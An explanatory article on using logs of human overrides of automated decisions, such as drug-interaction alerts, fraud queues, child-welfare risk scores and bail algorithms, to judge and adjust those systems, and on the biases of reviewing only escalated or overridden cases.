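# Learning from human overrides of automated decisions, and the bias from reviewing only escalated cases

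## How automated decisions come to be reviewed and overridden

An override is a person's rejection or change of what an automated system recommended or decided. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug despite a warning, a judge departs from a risk score, a fraud analyst releases a payment that software had held, or a programmer refuses a command that a coding agent proposed. Many organisations log overrides and use the log to change the system. They switch off alerts that people keep dismissing, move the score that triggers an alarm, or let the system do more before anyone checks it. Whether the log can support those changes depends on how cases reach a person and what the software stores when they do. Most of the published evidence comes from clinical software, so this section starts with a drug alert.

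### One alert, from order to log entry

A doctor might prescribe the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole for an infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and so raises the risk of bleeding. Before the order goes through, software checks the new drug and the patient's other drugs against a database of known interactions. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where the pharmacy department built the database from the warnings on drug package inserts and a match opens a pop-up window in real time. Unless someone has built in more, this kind of check considers only the pair of drugs and ignores the patient's latest clotting test and what the doctor already plans to do about the interaction.

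Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, gathered a year of drug interaction alerts from ten US sites and note that "hard stops", which nobody can bypass, are rare. Doctors usually either accept an alert or override it, and they can often pick a reason for the override from a list.

Medically, the doctor has more than two options, such as switching to another antibiotic, keeping both drugs while lowering the warfarin dose and testing the blood more often, or going ahead unchanged. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for training clinical AI on such responses, classifies them as accept, modify or reject. Accepting means doing what the system recommended, modifying means doing something different but related, and rejecting means taking some other course, which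 may have nothing to do with the recommendation. Modifying and rejecting both count as overrides.

Logs are often less detailed than that. *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health-data standards body HL7, defines how medical record systems connect to outside decision-support services. The service returns its advice as a "card", and the record system can later send back the card's identifier, the time, an outcome of either "accepted" or "overridden" and, optionally, a coded reason and a comment. Unless the card offered the lower dose as a suggestion, a doctor who halves the warfarin dose and a doctor who dismisses the card unread can both be logged as "overridden", with only the optional reason to distinguish them.

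Users often override a medication alert but still act on its warning. At the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied, users gave reasons like "dose adjusted" for about 100,000 overrides. For about 12,000 others, they said they would follow the alert, for instance by stopping the other drug.

A response recorded as "accepted" can also be ambiguous. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Clicking "accept" only moved the suggested orders into a shopping cart, where the user could still cancel them. The alert also had a button to defer the matter to the next visit, which is neither agreement nor disagreement, and its list of reasons for overriding included "will order different dose".

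Some responses leave almost no record. If the user never touches a card, the HL7 specification has the record system send no feedback, partly because the user might still act on the card later. In the emergency department studied in *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, when a doctor dropped a drug after a warning, the data showed an alert with no order attached. If the doctor then chose a replacement, the researchers had to count it as a separate new order because the data did not show the doctor's intention. An alert that changed the doctor's mind can therefore be harder to find in the data than one the doctor overrode.

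The recorded reasons for overrides are also often missing or meaningless. Two of the ten US sites required a reason. At the other eight, users gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides, depending on the site. The lists of reasons had from 3 to 100 options, and seven sites included options irrelevant to drug interactions (such as "patient is NOT pregnant"), usually because they used one list for every type of medication alert. Users picked irrelevant options about 85,000 times. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no reason for 37.7% of overrides. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were meaningless characters such as "Gjgfh", which people in a hurry type to get past the screen.

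Singh and colleagues want a fuller record that includes seven things: the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response, the action the clinician actually took, who the clinician was, the organisational and payment context, and how the patient fared afterwards. The US government's test method for certifying record systems, *Decision support interventions* (2025), required a minimum export of only the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location. An analyst with only those fields knows that someone disagreed, and when and where, but would have to check the patient's chart to find out whether the disagreement was sensible. That minimum may not last, because the federal health IT office (ONC) took up the decision-support criterion again in a deregulatory rule of October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

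### Which cases a person sees

With drug alerts, the doctor signs every order, and the software flags only some of them. The doctor accepts or overrides each alert, and the override log covers only these flagged orders. When the software misses a dangerous combination, the doctor signs as usual and nothing is logged. The order is still in the patient's record, but nobody has marked it as a case the software should have caught.

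Other systems decide the cases where they are confident and send the rest to a person. A bank's fraud software might approve most card payments, block the few that look most suspicious and queue the doubtful ones for an analyst. The analyst's decisions on the queue are logged as agreements or overrides. For the payments that the software approved or blocked alone, the bank has a record of the action but no human judgement on it. Some of the software's errors on these payments surface when a customer phones about a blocked card or disputes a charge weeks later, but others are never discovered.

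An escalated case is one that the system, or someone using it, sends to a person for a decision. All other cases are unescalated. The flagged prescription and the queued payment are both escalated cases. At the hospital, a doctor still handles the unescalated cases and may spot the danger without any comment from the software, but at the bank no person handles them.

A single piece of software can work in both ways. The HL7 specification lets a service return "system actions" alongside its cards, and the record system may apply these actions without showing them to the user. A feedback entry has to name a card, and these actions have none, so the feedback format has no place for a doctor's objection to them.

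### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The interaction database either finds a match or doesn't. Many other systems compute a score, such as an estimated probability of fraud or sepsis, and alert, act or escalate when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the organisation. Wherever it sets the threshold, some cases will fall on the wrong side. An alert on a case that needed no action is a false alarm, and a case that needed action but got no alert is a miss.

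Suppose a system scores 10,000 drug orders, of which 200 are in fact dangerous enough to need a change. The numbers are invented.

| | Needed action | Needed no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 150 | 850 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| No alert | 50 (misses) | 8,950 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that were warranted, which is 150 of 1,000, or 15%. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of cases needing action that the system catches, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves alone, which is 8,950 of 9,800, or about 91%. This system has high specificity but low precision because harmless orders far outnumber dangerous ones, so flagging even a small percentage of them produces many false alarms.

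Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the hospital raises it until only 500 orders trigger an alert, 120 of them dangerous. False alarms drop from 850 to 380 and precision rises to 24%, but misses go from 50 to 80 and recall falls to 60%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a needless interruption, which the hospital has to judge because the table doesn't show it.

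The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers reject or change. If doctors overrode every false alarm and nothing else, this rate would equal one minus the precision, or 85% at the original threshold. Doctors make mistakes, so the actual rate only approximates that figure. Because only alerts are reviewed, the log also lacks the counts of cases without alerts that are needed to calculate recall and specificity.

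### A ladder of autonomy levels

A system's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person approves or checks it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example. Three levels are enough for most purposes: the system advises, it acts after a person approves, or it acts and a person checks later.

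*CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI in billing codes, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides "autonomous" into three levels. The guide dates from 2021, and the panel that maintains it accepted clarifications to the categories in May 2026. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must either implement or reject, so it is advice despite the "autonomous" label. At Level II the physician gets a reasonable chance to stop an action before it happens. This resembles approval, but the action goes ahead if the physician does nothing, and that difference matters for the log. At Level III the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician steps in.

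*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. AI agents here are software that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An operator directs everything, while an observer can only watch. An approver hears from the agent only when a specified kind of risk requires approval, as in the bank's arrangement.

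Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They illustrate this with one agent whose model, tools and research task stay the same while the user's role changes at each level. A user acting as a collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work. A user acting as a consultant may be able to do neither, and has to message the agent to request changes, after which it revises the plan. The same disagreement would therefore appear as an edited document at one level and a chat message at the next, so override rates at the two levels would not measure the same thing.

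The level of automation is a design decision, so an organisation can raise it without retraining the system, and a low override rate is an obvious argument for doing so. But raising it also changes what the log means. While the software only advises, nothing happens until someone responds, so the log records agreement. Once the software acts by default, the log no longer distinguishes a physician who considered the action and agreed with it from one who never opened the notice.

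### Why organisations want to learn from overrides

The most obvious reason is the number of alerts. The ten sites in the study by Wright and colleagues logged 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016, and users overrode 91% of them. Each needless alert takes a little of a doctor's attention, so hospitals would like to drop these alerts if they could identify them.

Finding out by expert review would take about 258,000 hours if a pharmacist needed five minutes to judge each of those alerts against the patient's chart. The override log already exists because the doctors had to respond to the alerts anyway, and an analyst can query their responses in an afternoon. This makes it appealing to treat those responses as several million expert opinions.

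Singh and colleagues make the most ambitious version of this case. They treat an override as a labelled comparison, showing that a trained professional preferred one action to another for a particular patient. Chatbot developers collect similar comparisons by asking people which of two answers is better, then train a model to produce the kind people prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Singh and colleagues argue that clinical overrides are better training data because the person choosing is an expert, the choice has consequences, and the outcome can be seen later.

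Doctors did not have any of this in mind when they chose an override reason, though. Wright and colleagues list four common purposes for collecting these reasons: to improve the alerts, to document that the doctor knew of the risk (useful if a malpractice claim follows), to let the pharmacy know the same thing, and to make the doctor think twice. An entry such as "will monitor" may be good enough for a lawyer or a pharmacist but give an engineer very little evidence of whether the alert was worth showing.

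Anyone who wants to change a system based on its overrides therefore needs to know whether those overrides were right. An override is appropriate if independent reviewers, applying stated criteria, judge it to have been right. The fact that someone overrode a decision does not establish this. Acceptances need the same scrutiny, since a reviewer can accept a wrong decision. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer who sees a wrong decision overrides it. A low override rate could mean that the system is good or that the detection rate is low.

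The other question is whether the reviewed cases represent the unreviewed ones. In the hypothetical hospital, even reviewers who judged all 1,000 alerts correctly would miss the 50 dangerous orders that triggered no alert, because those orders are among the 9,000 they did not review.

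## What an override shows about a decision

When someone overrides a system, there are three separate questions: whether the system made an error, whether the person was right to disagree, and whether anyone came to harm. The answers can differ, even in the warfarin example.

Suppose an alert about bleeding is correct, and the doctor overrides it, halves the warfarin dose and orders a blood test for later in the week. The system made no error, but the override was still appropriate. It remains a good decision even if the patient bleeds anyway. A colleague might override the same alert and change nothing, which is inappropriate even if the patient is unharmed. The alert might also fire because the medication list still includes warfarin that the patient stopped taking last month. Then the system is wrong and overriding the alert is right, even if the doctor dismisses it without reading it.

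"System error" can mean that the software broke its own rule, or that it followed the rule and gave advice that didn't suit the patient. In the two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, two clinical pharmacists assessed 307 overridden alerts and found that 246 had fired as the rules intended and 244 overrides were appropriate. So in at least 183 cases, the alert worked as designed and the doctor was still right to override it. From here on, "error" means a recommendation that was wrong for the case, even if the software followed its rule.

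### Checking overrides against patients' records

To find out whether overrides were appropriate, researchers usually draw a sample of them, write criteria for each type of alert and have two clinicians apply the criteria to the patients' records. They report the clinicians' agreement as a kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Override rates ran from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the appropriate share of overrides ran from 29.4% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from the type of alert. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered hospital inpatients and had a physician and a pharmacist judge the overrides, with a kappa of 0.96. These are its results as Poly and colleagues tabulate them:

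| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% |

Doctors overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than duplicate-drug alerts, but more than a third of the interaction overrides were mistakes, compared with 2% of the duplicate-drug overrides. A hospital that removed the most frequently overridden alerts first would therefore start with the ones doctors were more often wrong to override.

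Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Over three years, prescribers at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area overrode 3,221 of 4,120 warnings (78.2%). Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and judged 85 appropriate (29.4%). Most of the appropriate ones involved a patient whose kidney function had fallen temporarily or was close to the cut-off. Someone who saw only the override rate might well have concluded that the warnings were useless.

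The 29.4% does come from an unusual group. Cho and colleagues sampled only from the 40 of 584 prescribers who had received more than 20 warnings, and took two-thirds of the sample from the 25 who overrode most. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also sampled frequent overriders, taking eight drug-interaction overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates. Of those 496 overrides, 338 (68.2%) were appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, severe drops in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a signalling chemical.

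The criteria matter as much as the sample. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined overrides for which intensive care doctors had picked "Inaccurate warning" as the reason. Reviewers agreed with the doctors on 40 of 48 allergy alerts (83%) and 21 of 30 dose alerts (70%), but on none of the 15 drug-interaction alerts. Under the study's criteria, an interaction override was inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare. Hardly any interaction alert could be "inaccurate" by that standard. The doctors may have meant that the risk was acceptable in a unit where nurses watch the patient's heart rhythm all day. In the review by Poly and colleagues, the range for drug-interaction overrides starts at 0%, and that figure comes from these 15 cases.

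A high kappa doesn't show that reviewers' judgments are right, because two reviewers can apply a questionable criterion consistently. Reviewers also agree less when they have to weigh the patient's whole situation. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Their kappa was 0.47 on whether the alert was clinically relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well.

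There is some evidence that these judgements track real harm. Five of the 23 studies in the review also looked for injuries from the drugs, and all five reported more injuries after inappropriate overrides. This supports the criteria on average, but the outcome of a single override does not show whether it was appropriate, because most risky prescriptions hurt nobody and some careful ones do.

Results also fail to carry over between hospitals. Poly and colleagues suggest revising allergy alerts early because doctors so often override them correctly. In the Saudi hospitals, though, reviewers found that only 23 of 37 overrides of ordinary allergy alerts were appropriate, and only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts for newly recorded allergies. A hospital that cut its allergy alerts because of the American figures could remove warnings that its own doctors wrongly ignore.

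### What the stated reasons add

Much of this chart review would be unnecessary if doctors explained their overrides, but about four-fifths of the 4.2 million overrides in the Saudi log came with no explanation. No reason was given for 37.7%, and another 43.3% carried the reason "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert.

Even users who give a sensible reason for overriding an alert often aren't saying that the alert was wrong. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%), which are both promises to follow the advice. Users overrode the blood-pressure alert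 in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

When a reason does make a factual claim, the claim may not hold up. In the kidney study, the prescribers' most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers accepted only 58 of the 180 overrides made for that reason.

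Free text has a better record, at least for finding software faults. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) came about after a student reading through overrides at Partners HealthCare in Boston happened to notice how furious some of the comments were. The team took the 120 alert rules that had at least ten comments, read up to 50 comments for each, and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that the alert had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart.

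One broken rule was meant to alert doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled sample) instead of a number. After the hospital fixed the rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule prompted doctors to prescribe a beta blocker for patients already taking one, because the software filed the beta blocker carvedilol under a different drug class. Comments on that rule included "you are stupid" and "He is on beta blocker!"

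Aaron and colleagues then tested whether a computer could identify the faulty rules from the comments alone. When they ranked rules by how often users commented, 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. Ranking by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a trained text classifier put 17 there. The hospital group now sends a daily email of all comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

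The "Inaccurate warning" button is a weaker version of the same thing. Only 22 of 493 intensive care providers used it, and it accounted for 1% of overrides, but its use on allergy alerts exposed specific faults. For instance, a seafood allergy recorded as an iodine allergy set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay, so the rest could keep causing the same alerts.

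A complaint can also be justified without any clinical disagreement. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt to verify a new inpatient's home medications, which fires if the physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. Overriding it shows that the alert came at the wrong moment, but the physician isn't disputing that someone should verify the medications.

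### One override rate, many error rates

Reviewing overrides leaves out the decisions that people accepted. A low override rate looks reassuring, but it depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-override rate (the probability that a reviewer overrides a right decision). Then:

override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

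The term *e*·*d* is the share of decisions that are wrong and overridden, and (1 − *e*)·*f* is the share that are right and overridden anyway. An organisation that sees only the total cannot tell these apart. Here are three situations that all produce a 3% override rate, per 1,000 decisions:

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Wrong and overridden | Right but overridden | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
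| 3% errors, reviewers catch all | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% errors, reviewers catch a tenth | 300 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| No errors, reviewers override 3% of right decisions | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The log contains 30 overrides and 970 acceptances in every row. In the middle row, more than a quarter of the accepted decisions are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a programmer who approves 97% of a coding agent's commands.

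Checking the overrides against charts splits the total into its two terms but doesn't separate *e* from *d*. How much this matters depends on the override rate. For the kidney warnings, if an appropriate override means that the warning was wrong for the patient, and if the 29.4% held for all the overrides, then 23% of the warnings were wrong and overridden. Prescribers accepted 22% of the warnings, and nobody checked those. The error share is therefore between 23%, if every accepted warning was right, and 45%, if every one was wrong. With a 3% override rate, the range would be 3% to 100%, even if every override had been appropriate. Override reviews are therefore nearly useless for systems that people mostly accept, though they are fairly informative about alerts that people mostly dismiss.

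Park and colleagues reviewed both overridden and accepted alerts, so their data give all three quantities. Treating the alert as the decision under review, 354 of 382 alerts were clinically irrelevant, which makes *e* 92.7%. Doctors overrode 340 of those 354, so *d* was 96%. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, so *f* was about 54%. Adding up the 355 overrides gives an override rate of 92.9%. (The sample came from 20 frequently overridden alerts and excluded drug interactions, so it doesn't describe the whole system.)

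Of the 355 overrides, 340 were justified, mostly because most of the alerts were bad. The same doctors dismissed more than half of the alerts that mattered. If the hospital improved the alerts until only 20% were irrelevant, and the doctors kept the same habits, the override rate would fall to 62% and only 31% of overrides would be appropriate, making the doctors look much worse. This may partly explain the poor results in the kidney study, where the designers had already switched off warnings for mild impairment to spare doctors the less important ones.

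In practice the habits would probably change too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians also miss true alarms. That would make *f* depend partly on past values of *e*. Both *d* and *f* also vary between reviewers. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), emergency staff overrode 4% of a set of drug–gene alerts, while rheumatologists overrode 57%.

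Acceptance is also weak evidence because logs can record overrides as acceptances. In the Seoul emergency department, doctors often let an order lapse after an alert, then entered the identical order again within 48 hours. The log counted these alerts as accepted. Park and colleagues reclassified at least 155 of the 182 accepted alerts in their sample as overrides. An earlier study by the same team, based on log data alone, had put the override rate at 61.9%, though a change of drug database and the choice of alerts may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

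People also accept decisions because they are hard to refuse. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system in which mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. The mandatory level is meant for the most dangerous prescriptions, so some of that difference must reflect risk, but the 96.9% does not measure how far doctors agreed with the alerts.

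### How a system's answer sways the reviewer

*d* is probably often low, because people who see a machine's answer tend to move towards it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, lowers *d*. It produces commission errors, where someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to disregard advice after seeing the system make mistakes, which raises *f*.

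*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each case came with a suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers did so 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%. These figures count readers as incorrect if they rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong rating, so readers probably detected the wrong suggestions somewhat more often than the figures indicate. Detection was still far from the near-perfect level that people tend to assume when they take a low override rate as good news.

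These figures don't show what the readers would have concluded unaided. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' unaided answers first. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with citations to medical sources. They judged whether the citations supported the model's answers and could change their own. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17.

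Whether physicians kept their right answer depended largely on how they read the citations. Those who saw no support in them for the wrong answer kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation backed the wrong answer did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the cases with misleading citations may simply have been harder. Even so, the result suggests that a single detection rate for a system can be misleading, because reviewers may catch most of the clumsy errors and miss most of the plausible ones. The 64.6% also covers only physicians who already knew the right answer, so detection across all of the model's errors was presumably lower.

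When the output is a number, reviewers can disagree with the system and still move their own estimate towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments experts replaced a correct judgement with a wrong AI figure. The AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more when time was short.

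A common measure of this pull is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40%, sees 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. A log would record a 10-point correction to the system, although the person's first estimate differed from the system's by 20 points. The size of a correction can therefore understate how much the reviewer would have disagreed without seeing the system's estimate, and anyone who treats corrected values as independent expert judgements will carry over part of the system's error.

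More time to check doesn't necessarily fix this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let people research a language model's answers online before judging them. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, showing people arguments for both possible answers did improve their accuracy when the model was wrong. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The result is probably more worrying for later, far more capable systems, because their errors should be harder for a non-specialist to spot.

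### Planted errors and blind second review

An organisation can measure *d* directly by planting errors: it slips decisions that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue and counts how many they override. Decisions it knows to be right give *f* in the same way. The identity then rearranges to give the error share:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers override 3% of all decisions, and that they override 40 of 100 planted errors and 1 of 100 decisions known to be right. The share of decisions that are wrong is then (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), or about 5%. Reviewers miss 60% of these errors, so they let through about three errors in every 100 decisions.

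This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the real errors are subtler and reviewers catch only a tenth of them, the error share is 22%, not 5%. Chanda and colleagues' result on citations suggests this is a realistic worry, as people who make up errors for a test may well make obvious ones. The estimate of *f* also has to be precise. One override in 100 right decisions is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and if *f* were 3%, right decisions alone could account for every override in the log. When overrides are rare, an organisation would need thousands of decisions known to be right to estimate *f* precisely.

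Planting errors is also awkward in live work. Someone has to intercept each planted error before it affects a real patient or customer, and reviewers who spot the pattern may start treating the queue as a test. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and readers may behave quite differently where mistakes are rare.

Blind second review avoids the need for fake cases. A second expert decides a sample of real cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's response, and the organisation compares all three. If the second expert's answer is a good enough stand-in for the truth, and the sample includes accepted decisions as well as overridden ones, the comparison gives *e*, *d* and *f* at once. Blinding matters because seeing the system's answer can influence the second reviewer just as it can the first. Most of the chart reviews above were not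 blind in this way, since their reviewers knew that an alert had fired and that the doctor had overridden it.

This takes expert time, and the second expert also makes mistakes. If two competent people would often disagree, some apparent system errors will just be differences of opinion. Several of the medication studies had a third person settle disagreements, which helps, but only if that person also hasn't seen the system's answer.

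### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed false risk scores to staff who decide whether to investigate child abuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how the staff responded, since it would be unethical to show them false scores deliberately.

Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send a call for investigation, or "screen it in". From August 2016, a tool gave them a score between 1 and 20 based on administrative records, such as past welfare contacts and criminal history. The tool labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

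The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs. The researchers later calculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores shown to workers. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory screen-in labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. They could tell wrong labels from correct ones to some extent, but they still screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation.

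Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated referrals that workers had screened in, compared with 15% of the rest, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been justified. When the correct calculation would have produced a mandatory label, workers screened cases in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk was more than 12 points too low.

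Staff decisions shifted when the tool arrived, which suggests that staff were not simply ignoring it. Before August 2016 they screened in 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%.

These results are much more encouraging than those of the mammogram experiment, and the working conditions probably explain much of the difference. The hotline workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including the correct values of the inputs that the tool had got wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later, who had never worked without a score, might not do as well.

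The comparison is also less clean than a randomised experiment. The fault affected some kinds of family record more than others, and some mismatches arose because facts about a case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, changed between the call and the recalculation. The researchers thought these changes had less effect on the scores. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have calculated, so the study measures how well staff compensated for bad inputs. It cannot show how well they would catch the model's own mistakes when the inputs were right, which is what most organisations want to learn from an override rate.

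The tool displayed only the score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers who could see the inputs might have noticed the fault itself, or might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

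## Whose overrides deserve more weight

A department's detection rate is an average over reviewers who may differ a lot. An organisation that knew which reviewers were usually right could learn more from the same log by giving their overrides more weight, but identifying those reviewers is hard.

How often someone overrides is a poor guide to how much weight their overrides deserve. In the study of kidney warnings, Cho and colleagues compared the 25 prescribers who overrode most often with 10 who overrode less often. Reviewers judged 28.4% of overrides in the first group appropriate and 31.6% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

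Job title is a weaker guide to the quality of overrides than the overall rates suggest. Physicians' overrides were appropriate 32.9% of the time and nurse practitioners' 22.1%, but the two groups were overriding warnings about different mixes of drugs. More than a third of the nurse practitioners' overrides involved the antibiotic nitrofurantoin or a few less common drugs, compared with about a tenth of the physicians'. Of these 46 overrides across both groups, reviewers judged only 2 appropriate. For the diabetes drug metformin, which made up nearly half the sample, the rates were close, at 31.6% for physicians and 29.7% for nurse practitioners. A fair comparison of the two groups would need them to face similar cases.

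### Judges who overrule a risk score

Some courts come close to providing that, because they assign cases to judges more or less at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

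A judge might override the algorithm because they are more lenient than whoever set the threshold, not because they predict better. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the defendants the judge released got into less trouble than the algorithm's would have, the judge's overrides improved on the algorithm.

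The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done. Because cases were randomly assigned to judges, defendants below a given score carried about the same underlying risk from one judge to the next, but some judges released nearly all of them and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against that judge's release rate, fitted a line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released. They repeated this at enough cut-offs to cover the judges' actual release rates.

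They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points.

These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the rest, the share was still at least 87%.

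Skill seemed to be a lasting trait, since judges' performance in the earlier and later halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise. Years of experience, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm made no detectable difference to skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on things the algorithm didn't consider, such as mental health and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

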